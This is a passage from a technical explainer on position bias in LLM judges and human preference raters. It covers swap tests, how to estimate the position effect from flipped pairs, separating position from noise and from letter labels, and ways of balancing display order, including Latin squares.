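GPT-4o-mini may be no more stable. It favored the second slot in both of these studies but the first slot in *PRIMEAPE*.

### The slot and the letter

In most of these prompts, the first response is labeled "A" and the second "B", and the labels stay in place when a researcher swaps the responses. A judge that seems to favor the first slot may therefore favor whatever comes first or the letter A.

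Suppose coming first adds p to the log-odds and being called "A" adds a. The usual prompt measures the two together:

b = p + a.

If the researcher labels the first response "B" and the second "A", the lean toward the first slot changes from p + a to p − a, where p is the effect of place and a is the effect of the letter. Half the sum of the two measurements is p, and half their difference is a. For example, a lean of 1.4 with the usual letters and 0.2 with the letters reversed would mean that place contributes 0.8 and the letter 0.6. The full design needs four versions of each pair, with both assignments of the letters for each order of the responses.

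Neither Xu and colleagues nor *BayesJudge* separated the effect of a response's position from the effect of its letter label, so their coefficients combine the two. The letters may have affected Xu and colleagues' results for the four open-weight judges, because they took those verdicts from the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. If a model is generally more inclined to write "A", b includes that inclination, whatever the order of the responses.

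*The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested judges by having them compare a response with itself, so any verdict other than a tie had to come from the slot or its letter. Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, called a tie in only 42.3% of these comparisons and otherwise leaned heavily toward slot A. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges called a tie in 95.8% and 99.6%, respectively.

The two judges in the last two results did lean toward slot B when the responses differed. On 500 ordinary comparisons in both orders, the researchers measured a bias of −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen and +0.89 for Nemotron. These figures are average verdicts, not log-odds. A judge can easily recognize two identical texts and call a tie, so comparing a response with itself can miss a bias that affects pairs of different responses.

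Biases of this size changed which responses won. In a tournament among four candidates, the researchers always put the candidate listed earlier in slot A. DeepSeek selected the last candidate for 44.6% of prompts, and Nemotron selected the first for 67.5%. A judge unaffected by position would have selected each about 25% of the time.

Showing each pair in both orders balances the letter labels as well as the positions, so a developer who does this doesn't need to know which of the two causes the bias. The cause matters when someone wants to reuse an estimate of b. If most of b comes from the letter A, the estimate may not hold for a prompt that calls the responses "Response 1" and "Response 2".

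### Are stronger judges less affected?

Stronger judges change fewer verdicts when the two responses are swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five judges that best matched human preferences kept about 81% of their verdicts after a swap, while the three small models that often produced invalid output kept 39%. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges on MT-Bench, the median position bias was about 0.03 for the group that contains the 2026 frontier models and 0.05 for the rest.

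Judges differ more in how much position sways them when the questions are difficult. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% to 38% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 8% to 25%, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths. Each JudgeBench pair has one correct answer, so the responses are far apart for a judge that can identify it and nearly tied for one that can't.

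The underlying lean toward one position doesn't decline as consistently as models improve. Norman and colleagues found that agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, but so did position bias on MT-Bench, from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083. The smaller and cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013. Before running their frontier tests, the researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini did. In Xu and colleagues' data, the larger Claude models have a much bigger b than Haiku, while DeepSeek's newer models have almost none and its older chat model has the largest second-slot effect in the table.

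Flip rates don't always track b, because they also depend on the score gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a b of +1.42 in Xu and colleagues' study but a position bias of only 0.015 in Norman and colleagues'. Part of this difference may arise because MT-Bench contains many pairs with a clear winner. If one response were better by 4 in log-odds, a judge with a b of 1.42 would choose the first slot only 53% of the time, averaged over both orders, and would look almost unbiased. The task and the prompt may account for the rest of the difference, as they seem to for Haiku.

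Developers often build preference data by comparing two responses from the same model, which tend to be close in quality. A strong judge that looks unbiased on a benchmark full of clear winners could still label many of these pairs based on position.

Most of the results for recent models also come from judges that answered with little or no reasoning. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even, and they warn that the results might differ with it on. Xu and colleagues left extended thinking off for the Claude models and limited GPT-5.1 to 64 tokens, a few dozen words. They dropped GPT-5.5 because they received only about 30% of its verdicts.

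The newest judges in these studies include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models are already in use. *PRIMEAPE* was prepared with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, but the strongest judges it tested were from 2025. Since b has changed sign between versions of a model, a developer who adopts a newer judge would need to measure b again.

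## Measuring the position effect with swapped pairs

A developer can measure b for a new judge with a swap test. The developer shows the judge each pair in both orders, then counts how often it picks the same response both times and how often it picks the same slot.

### Filling the four-cell table

The pairs should come from the same pool that the judge will later label, because b changes with the material. The developer presents each pair in both orders and keeps everything else the same, including the letters, which stay with their slots. An LLM judge should see each order in a fresh prompt, and it is safer to give the two orders to different human raters.

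The developer then has to translate each verdict from a slot back to a response. In *BayesJudge*, "A" means response i and "B" means response j in the original order. After the swap, "A" means j and "B" means i, while a tie stays a tie. An analyst who compares the raw letters will get the result backwards, because a judge that answers "A" both times looks consistent but has picked two different responses.

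Without ties, every pair falls into one of four cells. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 pairs like the running example, with Δ = 0.4 and b = 1, so that response i wins 80.2% of the time when first and 35.4% when second. If chance affects the two labels independently, response i should win both times in 0.802 × 0.354 = 28.4% of pairs. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives the other three cells.

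| | i wins when second | j wins when i is second |
|---|---|---|
| **i wins when first** | 284 (i both times) | 518 (first slot both times) |
| **j wins when i is first** | 70 (second slot both times) | 128 (j both times) |

Three common measures come straight from this table:

- The first-slot share is the fraction of all labels that went to the first slot. The 518 pairs contribute two such labels each and the 412 consistent pairs contribute one each, which makes 1,448 of 2,000, or 72.4%.
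- The flip rate is the fraction of pairs whose winner changed: 518 + 70 = 588 of 1,000, or 58.8%.
- Position consistency is the fraction of pairs with the same winner in both orders: 412 of 1,000, or 41.2%.

If the judge can call ties, some pairs will have a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Studies differ on whether to count these as flips, so comparing two flip rates requires checking how each study defines a flip.

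Shi and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, added a measure called preference fairness to show which way the flips lean. Some earlier studies had looked only at flipped pairs, so a judge that flipped two pairs in 1,000, both toward the first slot, would have appeared as biased as possible. Write f for the number of pairs that went to the first slot both times, s for the number that went to the second, and n for all pairs. Preference fairness starts from

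s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s),

and rescales the result to run from −1, when the first slot wins every time, to +1, when the second does. The expression looks complicated but simplifies to s − f, so preference fairness is just (s − f)/n. In the example it is (70 − 518)/1,000 = −0.448.

Without ties, this is the first-slot share on another scale, since 1 − 2 × 0.724 is also −0.448. For the same data, the position score in *PRIMEAPE* would be +0.448, and the position bias that Norman and colleagues report would be 0.224. Their figure has no sign, so it doesn't show which slot a judge favored.

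### Recovering b from the flipped pairs

The table below keeps b at 1 and changes only the score gap.

| | Δ = 0.4 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First slot both times, per 1,000 pairs | 518 | 47 |
| Second slot both times, per 1,000 pairs | 70 | 6 |
| First-slot share | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| Flip rate | 58.8% | 5.3% |
| Ratio of the two counts, before rounding | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The first-slot share moves close to 50% and the flip rate drops as the gap widens. The ratio of the two kinds of flip does not change, however, and half its natural logarithm gives b:

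½ ln(518/70) = 1.00.

This works because the score gap cancels. When i is in the first slot, the odds that the first slot wins are e^(b + Δ). When j is there, they are e^(b − Δ). If the two labels are independent, then for any pair

P(first slot both times) / P(second slot both times) = e^(b + Δ) × e^(b − Δ) = e^(2b).

Every pair has the same ratio regardless of its gap, so the totals over a mixed set of pairs have that ratio too. The developer therefore does not need to know which response is better or estimate the gaps. With 588 flipped pairs, the 95% margin of error on b is about ±0.12.

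Ties do not invalidate the calculation, at least in the model *BayesJudge* uses, because the tendency to call a tie is the same in both orders and cancels along with the score gap. *BayesJudge* also proves that data from a single order cannot identify the position effect, because they depend only on the sum of the position effect and the score gap.

The formula is valid only if b is constant and each label has its own independent randomness. A judge at temperature 0 has little or no such randomness. If it had a constant b of 1 and no other sensitivity to order, its preference would change after a swap only for pairs with a gap smaller than 1. It would choose the first slot both times for those pairs, so the cell for the second slot would be empty. In practice, a swap can also affect individual pairs unpredictably, so the cell may not be quite empty. An estimate of b from a judge at temperature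 0 is therefore not on the same scale as one from a judge whose answers vary from run to run.

### Telling position from noise

A pair can flip by chance even if order has no effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, calculates the maximum rate of such flips. If a judge picks response i with probability p in either order, its two labels will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The judges in the study flipped 55.4% of pairs, more than independent noise can explain.

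A flip rate below 50% cannot by itself distinguish a position effect from noise. Even above 50%, it can be a poor guide to the position effect. At a gap of 0.4, noise alone would make a judge flip 48% of pairs, and a position effect of b = 1 would raise this only to 58.8%.

Repeating some of the judgments in the same order solves this problem. In the running example, two labels for the same pair disagree 38.7% of the time when the order is the same, averaged over the two orders, and 58.8% of the time when the orders are opposite. Only the difference, 20.1 points, is due to position. Moving response i from the second slot to the first raises its chance of winning by 0.448, and the difference is the square of that increase (0.448² ≈ 0.201). Over a mixed set of pairs, the difference is the average of these squares.

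Shi and colleagues measure agreement between repeats with repetition stability. For each question, they run the judge several times on the same input and take the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They then average these shares across questions. They used three runs at temperature 1. The scale is easy to misread because, with two options and three runs, a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75.

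In that design, the chance that two repeats disagree is twice the difference between 1 and the repetition stability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both had a repetition stability of 0.97, so two repeats would disagree about 6% of the time. Yet after a swap, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 38%. The comparison is rough because the repeats covered only a sample of the pairs, but noise explains little of the gap between these two judges.

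Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran the same comparison with no randomness in the judges' answers. They tested three small Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 pairs from JudgeBench. Repeating the original order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 50.4% of the 534 pairs in the main test. The repeats show that it was not guessing at random, although random guessing would produce about the same rate.

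Shaik and colleagues point out that a flip may come from a steady preference for one slot or from an order effect specific to one comparison. To tell these apart, a developer has to check whether the flips go mostly to the same slot.

Repeats can mislead when a service stores answers and returns the stored copy for an identical prompt. This would make any judge look perfectly stable, so Norman and colleagues turned caching off. They recommend at least three repeats and, when test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, checking that position bias is below 0.10, which means a first-slot share between 40% and 60%. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B failed this check, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The limit is loose for benchmarks with many clear winners, because at a gap of 4, a judge with a b of 1 would pass with a bias of 0.02.

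The order of the two answers also has to stay fixed across repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked each question 50 times with the answers in random order and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts departed from the majority. The paper calls this a flip rate, but it includes both noise and position effects. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Abel Yagubyan, who ran the study, suggests that small numerical variations in OpenAI's servers likely cause such splits. But if the order was random in these runs too, a judge that always chose the answer in the same position would also have split about evenly.

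The lean toward one position sometimes changes between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which language models chose between pairs of texts. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and then 49% of the time. Repeating individual judgments within one run would not reveal such a change, so the whole swap test is worth repeating on another occasion.

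### Leans that cancel out

Opposite leans cancel out in the first-slot share of a group of judges, as they can among human voters. Suppose one judge has a b of 1, another has a b of −1, and each labels 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.4. Between them, they choose the first slot both times for 588 pairs and the second slot both times for another 588. The first-slot share is exactly 50% and the estimate of b is zero, although both judges have a strong lean.

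The flip rate does not cancel and remains at 58.8%. The 20.1-point difference between swaps and repeats does not cancel either, because it depends on the square of the judge's lean, which is positive in either direction. A first-slot share near 50% together with far more disagreement after swaps than after repeats is therefore a sign that the data contain leans in different directions.

This can easily happen on a real panel. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues measured a preference fairness of −0.12 for GPT-4o, which means a first-slot share of about 56%, and +0.10 for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 45%. An equal mix of the two would have a share of 50.5%. The same can happen within one judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored +0.30 on MT-Bench and −0.05 on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. A separate table for each judge and each kind of task avoids the problem.

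Win rates can also hide the position effect. If each response appears equally often in both slots, a judge that always picks the first text gives every response a win rate of 50%. A reader who saw only the win rates might conclude that the judge found the responses equally good. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* notes that a habit of picking by position can mask a preference.

### Splitting a numerical score

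Some judges and reward models return a number instead of a choice, which makes the position effect easier to see. Write s(i, j) for the score when i is first and j is second, with positive values favoring the first slot. The two orders then give

content part = ½[s(i, j) − s(j, i)],

order part = ½[s(i, j) + s(j, i)].

If the scores are log-odds from the model with a position term, s(i, j) is Δ + b and s(j, i) is −Δ + b, so the content part is Δ and the order part is b. In the running example, the scores are 1.4 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.4 and b is 1. When the scores have no noise, a single pair is enough to find b, whereas estimating b from labels requires counts over many pairs.

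*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used this split to correct a result from an earlier version of the paper. Kirin had trained a small network, the evaluator, to predict which of two responses people preferred, using a language model's internal activations as it processed both. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. The earlier version reported 95.2% accuracy.

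That test had always put the preferred response first. When Kirin repeated it on all 8,552 test pairs in both orders, the evaluator was right in 94.9% of pairs with the preferred response first and 19.2% with it second. It chose the first slot both times in 75.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it was right both times in about 19% of pairs, was wrong both times in about 5%, and almost never chose the second slot twice.

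The content part alone identified the preferred response in 64.7% of pairs. This is higher than the 57% average of the two accuracies because separating the two parts recovers the evaluator's preference in pairs where the order part had outweighed it. The order part averaged +1.26 and was typically about 1.5 times as large as the content part.

Kirin had checked for an order effect in the first version by swapping 100 pairs, and the scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94. This showed that the evaluator responded to content, but not that it reversed its judgment when the responses changed places. Adding the same constant to every score does not change a correlation. If the scores are Δ + b and −Δ + b, their correlation is exactly −1 whether b is 0 or 100. The check therefore could not reveal a constant lean toward the first slot, but the average order part would have.

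The same fault had produced a false story about training. The table shows the evaluator's accuracy after each pass through the training data.

| Training pass | Preferred response always first | Both orders combined | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

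The evaluator's ability to recognize the preferred response rose slightly and then leveled off, while its bias toward the first slot grew and then disappeared. Kirin had originally reported this as a peak after the second pass followed by a collapse, and credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right moment. The bias developed even though he had trained the evaluator on pairs in random order.

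The same mistake can occur in other evaluations. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, always lists the correct response first. They randomized the order because a judge that always chose the first response would otherwise score 100%.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging pairs of images, agreed with human preferences on 91.7% of pairs in the benchmark's original order but only 61.5% after a swap, for an average of 76.6%. A gap this wide almost certainly means that the preferred image came first in most pairs. If the preferred images had been evenly split between the slots, a swap would have moved as many into the favored slot as out of it, and the two accuracies would have been similar however strongly the judge favored one slot. A small gap therefore indicates little position bias only if the better response always starts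 in the same slot.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) applied the split to an LLM judge that compared recordings of AI coding sessions. When the judge compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the content part favored Opus by 0.37 to 0.51 on five measures, while the order part never exceeded 0.03. The judge worked mainly from separate written reviews of each session, which may have limited the effect of order. But these figures are averages, so opposite effects in individual comparisons could have canceled out. Podivilov and colleagues say the check does not rule out position bias.

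### How many pairs to judge

Small position effects take many labels to detect. Suppose a developer collects independent labels in random order and wants an 80% chance of detecting a lean, using the usual 5% significance level. If the true first-slot share differs from one half by d, the number of labels needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 1.96 / d².

The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a share of 52.5%, d (the difference from one half) is 0.025 and n is about 3,100. Halving d quadruples the number of labels needed.

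A b of 0.1 gives a share of 52.5% when the responses are equally good. With a gap of 2, the same b gives a share of only 51.05%, and the developer would need about 18,000 labels.

Judging each pair in both orders can reduce the number of labels needed. Only the flipped pairs carry information about b, and when b is 0.1, the first slot wins in 55% of them, whatever the gap. Detecting this takes about 790 flipped pairs. If the responses are equally good, half of all pairs flip, so the developer needs about 1,600 pairs, or about 3,100 labels, the same as before. At a gap of 2, about 21% flip, so the developer needs about 3,700 pairs, or 7,500 labels, which is less than half the number needed with independent labels in random order.

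Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second judgment. They trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict to predict whether a swap would change that verdict. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the pair that flipped 62% to 85% of the time on JudgeBench, depending on the judge. The method works only for models whose activations are accessible, and it doesn't show which slot the judge favors. They still recommend judging a sample of pairs in both orders in any new setting.

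These calculations assume independent labels, and many labels from a few raters or a few questions carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Repeating one question thousands of times would measure the lean on that question very precisely but reveal little about the lean on others. Even for a single question, a few dozen repeats reveal only a large lean. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, at least 33 of a question's 50 verdicts (66%) had to go the same way to count as significant. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to judge more pairs and repeat only enough of them to estimate the noise.

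## Choosing which response is shown first

A swap test estimates b but doesn't remove the position effect from the training labels. How much the effect harms those labels depends on which responses appear in which slot. A developer can control that assignment before collecting labels, usually with little effort, but cannot change it afterwards.

### How an uneven display reverses a preference

Suppose response i is slightly worse than response j, with Δ = −0.2, and the rater has a b of 1. Response i then wins 69.0% of the time when it comes first and 23.1% when it comes second. If it comes first in a share q of the labels, its overall win rate is

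q × σ(0.8) + (1 − q) × σ(−1.2).

When q is 50%, response i wins 46.1% of the labels, and a reward model trained on them correctly ranks it below response j. When q is 75%, response i wins 57.5%, and the reward model wrongly ranks it above j. The ranking reverses once q passes 58.6%, so even a modest imbalance can cause this error.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of order imbalance on real verdicts from five order-sensitive judges. They had both orders for every comparison, but fitted rankings to a version of the data in which only 5% of comparisons were in the swapped order. A Bradley-Terry ranking that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human choices, while models with a position term stayed stable.

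Imbalance often comes from software rather than a deliberate choice. A script that compares a new model with an old one may always put the new model's output first. Sorting files can have the same effect. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts. Sorting the images by identifier usually put the same image generator first.

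Seo therefore showed each set of images in three rotated orders. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its picks were spread evenly across positions. For one prompt, about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image in all three orders, so the human rating of the image it returned was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

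Speed can also determine position if an interface displays each response as soon as it arrives and puts the first one on top. *Copilot Arena* avoids this by waiting for both code completions before it displays either. Algorithms that choose the next comparison can also cause imbalance. In the ranking experiments by Xu and colleagues, the selection rule also chose which answer came first, so the order was not randomized. Their main ranking model includes a position term to account for this, but simple win counts would not correct for it.

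Filtering votes after collection can undo the randomization of their order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses votes from Copilot Arena, which randomized the order, but keeps only those in which the programmer accepted the second completion. This filter is sensible because a programmer may accept the first completion without looking at the other. But it leaves the preferred completion second in every record, so a judge that always picked the second would agree with every vote unless someone shuffled the pairs first.

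This filter also exaggerates the score gap when raters lean toward the first slot, because the responses that win from the second slot tend to be clearly better. In the running example, with Δ = 0.4 and b = 1, response i wins from the second slot 35.4% of the time and response j 19.8% of the time. Response i therefore wins 64.2% of the surviving records, and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates a gap of 0.58 instead of 0.4.

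### Four ways to assign the slots

| Design | What it guarantees | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Nothing about balance | None | Position passes for quality |
| Independent random order for each label | No link between slot and response, on average | A coin flip | Chance imbalance in small groups |
| Balanced order within each rater or model pair | Equal counts for that rater or model pair | Planning | Lost labels, or imbalance in other groups |
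| Both orders for every pair | Equal counts for every response | Two labels per pair | People remember pairs, and the budget covers fewer of them |

A fixed order is harmless if either response was equally likely to come first, as when a developer samples two responses from the same model with the same settings and shows them in the order they were sampled. That no longer holds if the responses come from different models, or if some step sorts them by length, score or correctness.

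If the better answers always appear in the same position, the data cannot show how much position affected people's choices. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. The source file always lists the correct answer as Option 1, and the study's interface kept that order. People chose Option 1 for 38.2% of their answers, compared with 20.9% on other question sets with randomized options. The paper treats this difference as a sign of positional bias, but people who knew the correct answer would also have chosen Option 1 more often.

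**Randomizing the order independently for each label** removes any systematic link between a response's position and its author, length, quality or any other feature, including those nobody thought to check. It also lets researchers directly estimate how much a judge favors one position on average. In *PerSo*, which randomized the order of two persuaders, 12 of 15 language models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three chose the second in 60% to 65.5% of cases. When Wedgwood and colleagues randomized positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time.

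Random order balances the slots only on average. In the example with Δ = −0.2, the worse response becomes the expected winner if it is shown first for at least six of ten labels, which happens 38% of the time with a coin flip. With 100 labels, the chance of a harmful imbalance falls to about 4%. A large dataset will be close to balanced overall but can still contain small unbalanced groups, such as the comparisons between two rarely used models.

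Whether a study randomizes the order once per item or separately for each person also matters. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 annotators to compare AI-written answers with real ones from discussion platforms, and randomized the order "at the item level". If a study draws one order per item and shows it to ten people, position bias favors the same response in all ten labels, and averaging does not remove it. Drawing the order separately for each person avoids this.

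Position can also affect several questions about the same display in the same way. In that study, annotators judged on one page which answer looked more human and which they would prefer to like or endorse. An annotator who favored the answer on the left would tend to choose it for both questions, so the two judgments could look more closely related than they are. Random order prevents this bias from favoring AI answers over human ones, but the bias can still affect both judgments on a page.

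A developer can prepare a list with equal numbers of "new model first" and "old model first", shuffle it, and use it to set the order of each display instead of flipping a coin each time. Balancing the order within each pair of models helps keep position effects from favoring either model. Balancing it within each rater matters when position affects raters differently and the developer wants to learn about individual raters.

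For example, uneven display order could matter in Community Alignment, a dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced partly to support personalization. Its median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, few enough that an uneven order could distort one person's apparent tastes even if the imbalances cancel out across all 3,603 annotators.

Removing labels after collection can upset an exact balance in presentation order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use stored facts about their users, removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and other problems, a loss that would probably be large enough to do so. Balancing the order within each model pair can also leave it uneven within a topic. Strict alternation is also risky because the prompts may follow a pattern of their own. If every second prompt is about code, the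 new model could come first on every code prompt and second on all the others.

**Showing every pair in both orders** puts each response in each position equally often, whatever its topic, length or author, and lets an analyst separate the position effect b from the score gaps between responses. It requires twice as many judgments per pair, and the developer needs a rule for pairs whose two labels disagree.

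### What balancing leaves behind

As the running example showed, even a perfectly balanced display shrinks the gap that a reward model learns. The average win rate of response i is

½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)],

while the order-free win rate is σ(Δ). To compare them, Cai and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It is a rescaled logistic function: σ(x) = ½[1 + tanh(x/2)]. Write u for tanh(Δ/2) and t for tanh(b/2). The formula for the tanh of a sum then gives

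average win rate − ½ = [σ(Δ) − ½] × (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²).

The term σ(Δ) − ½ is the order-free lead over an even split. When b is not zero, the fraction is between 0 and 1, so balancing shrinks the lead but never changes its sign. In the running example, the order-free lead is 9.9 percentage points and the fraction is 0.79, which leaves a lead of 7.8 points, or a win rate of 57.8%.

A Bradley-Terry fit converts this win rate back into a score gap. Some algebra gives the gap it reads as

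Δ + ln[(cosh b + e^Δ)/(1 + e^Δ cosh b)],

where cosh b is the average of e^b and e^(−b). The table gives the result for several true gaps.

| True gap Δ | Gap read when b = 1 | Gap read when b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 2.74 |

The fit shrinks the gap by the largest proportion when the gap is small. It multiplies a gap near zero by 1 − t², which is 0.79 when b is 1 and 0.42 when b is 2. From a very large gap, it subtracts an almost fixed amount, ln(cosh b), which is 0.43 when b is 1 and 1.33 when b is 2.

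Because the shrinkage varies with the gap, one score per response generally cannot reproduce all the averaged win rates. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and b is 2. Fitting the best and middle responses gives a gap of 0.45, and fitting the middle and worst gives the same. The best and worst should then differ by 0.90, but comparing them directly gives 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for almost any set of scores if b is not zero and raters compare three responses in all three pairings. They add that the best single set of scores may still be a close approximation, especially when b is small.

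These errors matter more for the size of rewards than for the ranking of responses. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would change only the reward's scale, but b differs between judges, so the amount of shrinkage does too. A true gap of 1 would be estimated as 1.00 from a judge with no position effect and as 0.45 from a judge with a b of 2. If the first judge labelled all the prose pairs and the second labelled all the coding pairs, the reward model would learn a smaller gap between good and bad code than between good and bad prose, even if the true gaps were the same.

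A smaller lead also takes more labels to detect. When the true gap is 0.4 and b is 2, an analyst who counts wins under independent random order needs about 5.6 times as many labels as with no position effect. The multiple falls to about 2.4 if each response appears exactly equally often in each slot and the analyst allows for this when calculating the margin of error. Exact balance removes the noise caused by chance differences in how often a response comes first.

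### A second label or a new pair

If the costs are equal, labeling a new pair is usually better for training a reward model than labeling the same pair again in the other order. A second label reduces the uncertainty about one pair, while a new pair also adds information about how responses vary.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often one model's responses beat another's. The first model's response is better by 2.4 in half of the pairs and worse by 1.6 in the other half, and b is 1. With 1,000 labels, judging 500 pairs in both orders gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Judging 1,000 different pairs once each, with each model shown first in half of them, gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Judging pairs in both orders would take about 1,480 labels to match that precision.

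Relabelling makes more sense when new pairs are scarce or expensive, as when experts must write the prompts. It is also better when the developer wants to measure b or needs to know which individual labels depend on order. For a benchmark with a fixed set of pairs, labelling each pair in both orders is the natural choice if the budget allows.

Many projects, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, already buy several labels per pair and could split them between the two orders at no extra cost. With three people, two would see one order and one would see the other, so the developer should randomly choose, for each pair, which order gets the extra person. If position strongly affected the ratings, a later filter like HelpSteer3's, which keeps the three ratings that agree most, would tend to discard ratings from the order fewer people saw.

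### When a person has seen the pair before

A person who judges a pair in both orders may remember their first choice and repeat it, as the CoBBLEr workers could. The second label then carries over any position effect in the first, so using both orders no longer balances it out. If a rater always repeats the first choice, the second label adds no information.

People don't always prefer the same response when they judge a pair again a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other choices may have changed to ties, because the scale included "about the same".

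These results suggest that three days is long enough for many people to make a new judgment instead of repeating the old one, although ten participants is a small sample. They also show how much people's choices can change over time without any swap, so changes after a delayed swap are weak evidence of a position effect.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studied choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made. It reports that annotators did not detect swapped preferences. This suggests that annotators may remember their choices poorly, though they could still recognize the responses. The finding is also a reason to hide earlier choices, since a person who accepts a displayed choice as their own may then defend it.

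The simplest solution is to show the two orders to different people. If the developer assigns people at random, differences in taste add noise to each pair but don't systematically favor either slot. If the same person has to judge both orders, it helps to separate the two judgments by days and many other pairs, and to choose at random which order comes first.

### Lists of four or more responses

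Some interfaces ask for a choice or ranking among several responses. Reversing the list is not enough to balance it. In a list of four, the first response would appear only in the first and last slots, never in the middle two. Using every possible order would balance the list completely, but four responses have 24 orders and five have 120.

A Latin square needs only as many displays as there are responses. With responses W, X, Y and Z, four displays are enough for each response to appear once in every slot.

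| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Display 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Display 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| Display 4 | Z | W | X | Y |

If the developer uses the four displays equally often, any constant advantage of a slot helps all four responses equally. Seo's three rotations put each image in every slot once for sets of three images. For sets of four, they leave each image out of one slot, and a fourth rotation would fix this.

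The square balances the slots but not which response follows which. Response X comes directly after W in three of the four displays and never directly after Y or Z. If W is excellent, X may look worse by contrast. A different square solves this, with the displays W X Z Y, X Y W Z, Y Z X W and Z W Y X. Each response still appears once in every slot, and it comes directly after each of the others once. It comes somewhere before each of the others in two of the four displays, which helps if the developer later turns the rankings into pairwise labels. With three or five responses, this balance takes twice as many displays as there are responses.

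Random order is more common in practice. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared five versions of a model on 3,000 questions. They had GPT-5.2 rank the five responses to each question five times, in a new random order each time, and converted the rankings into pairwise wins. On any single question, a given response has a 33% chance of never appearing first. A Latin square would have put each response in each position once with the same number of calls. The difference matters for the winner on each question but much less for the overall ranking, because chance imbalances average out over 15,000 calls.

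The options on a rating scale need the same treatment. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that pick a score from a list of descriptions. Their choice may depend on where each description appears, so the paper uses a set of orders in which every score appears exactly twice in each position.

Lists also create more ways for one kind of response to always appear in the same position. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, a model wrote three responses together to make them diverse, and the researchers added a fourth from Llama with its default settings. If an interface showed the responses in the order they were generated, the default response would always be last, and a preference against the last position would look like a preference for diversity. Shuffling all four responses before display prevents this.

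### When the effect differs between responses

Balancing preserves the ranking of two responses only if both gain the same amount from a slot. Suppose response i gains b_i when it comes first and response j gains b_j. The log-odds that i wins are then Δ + b_i when i is first and Δ − b_j when j is first. Their average is

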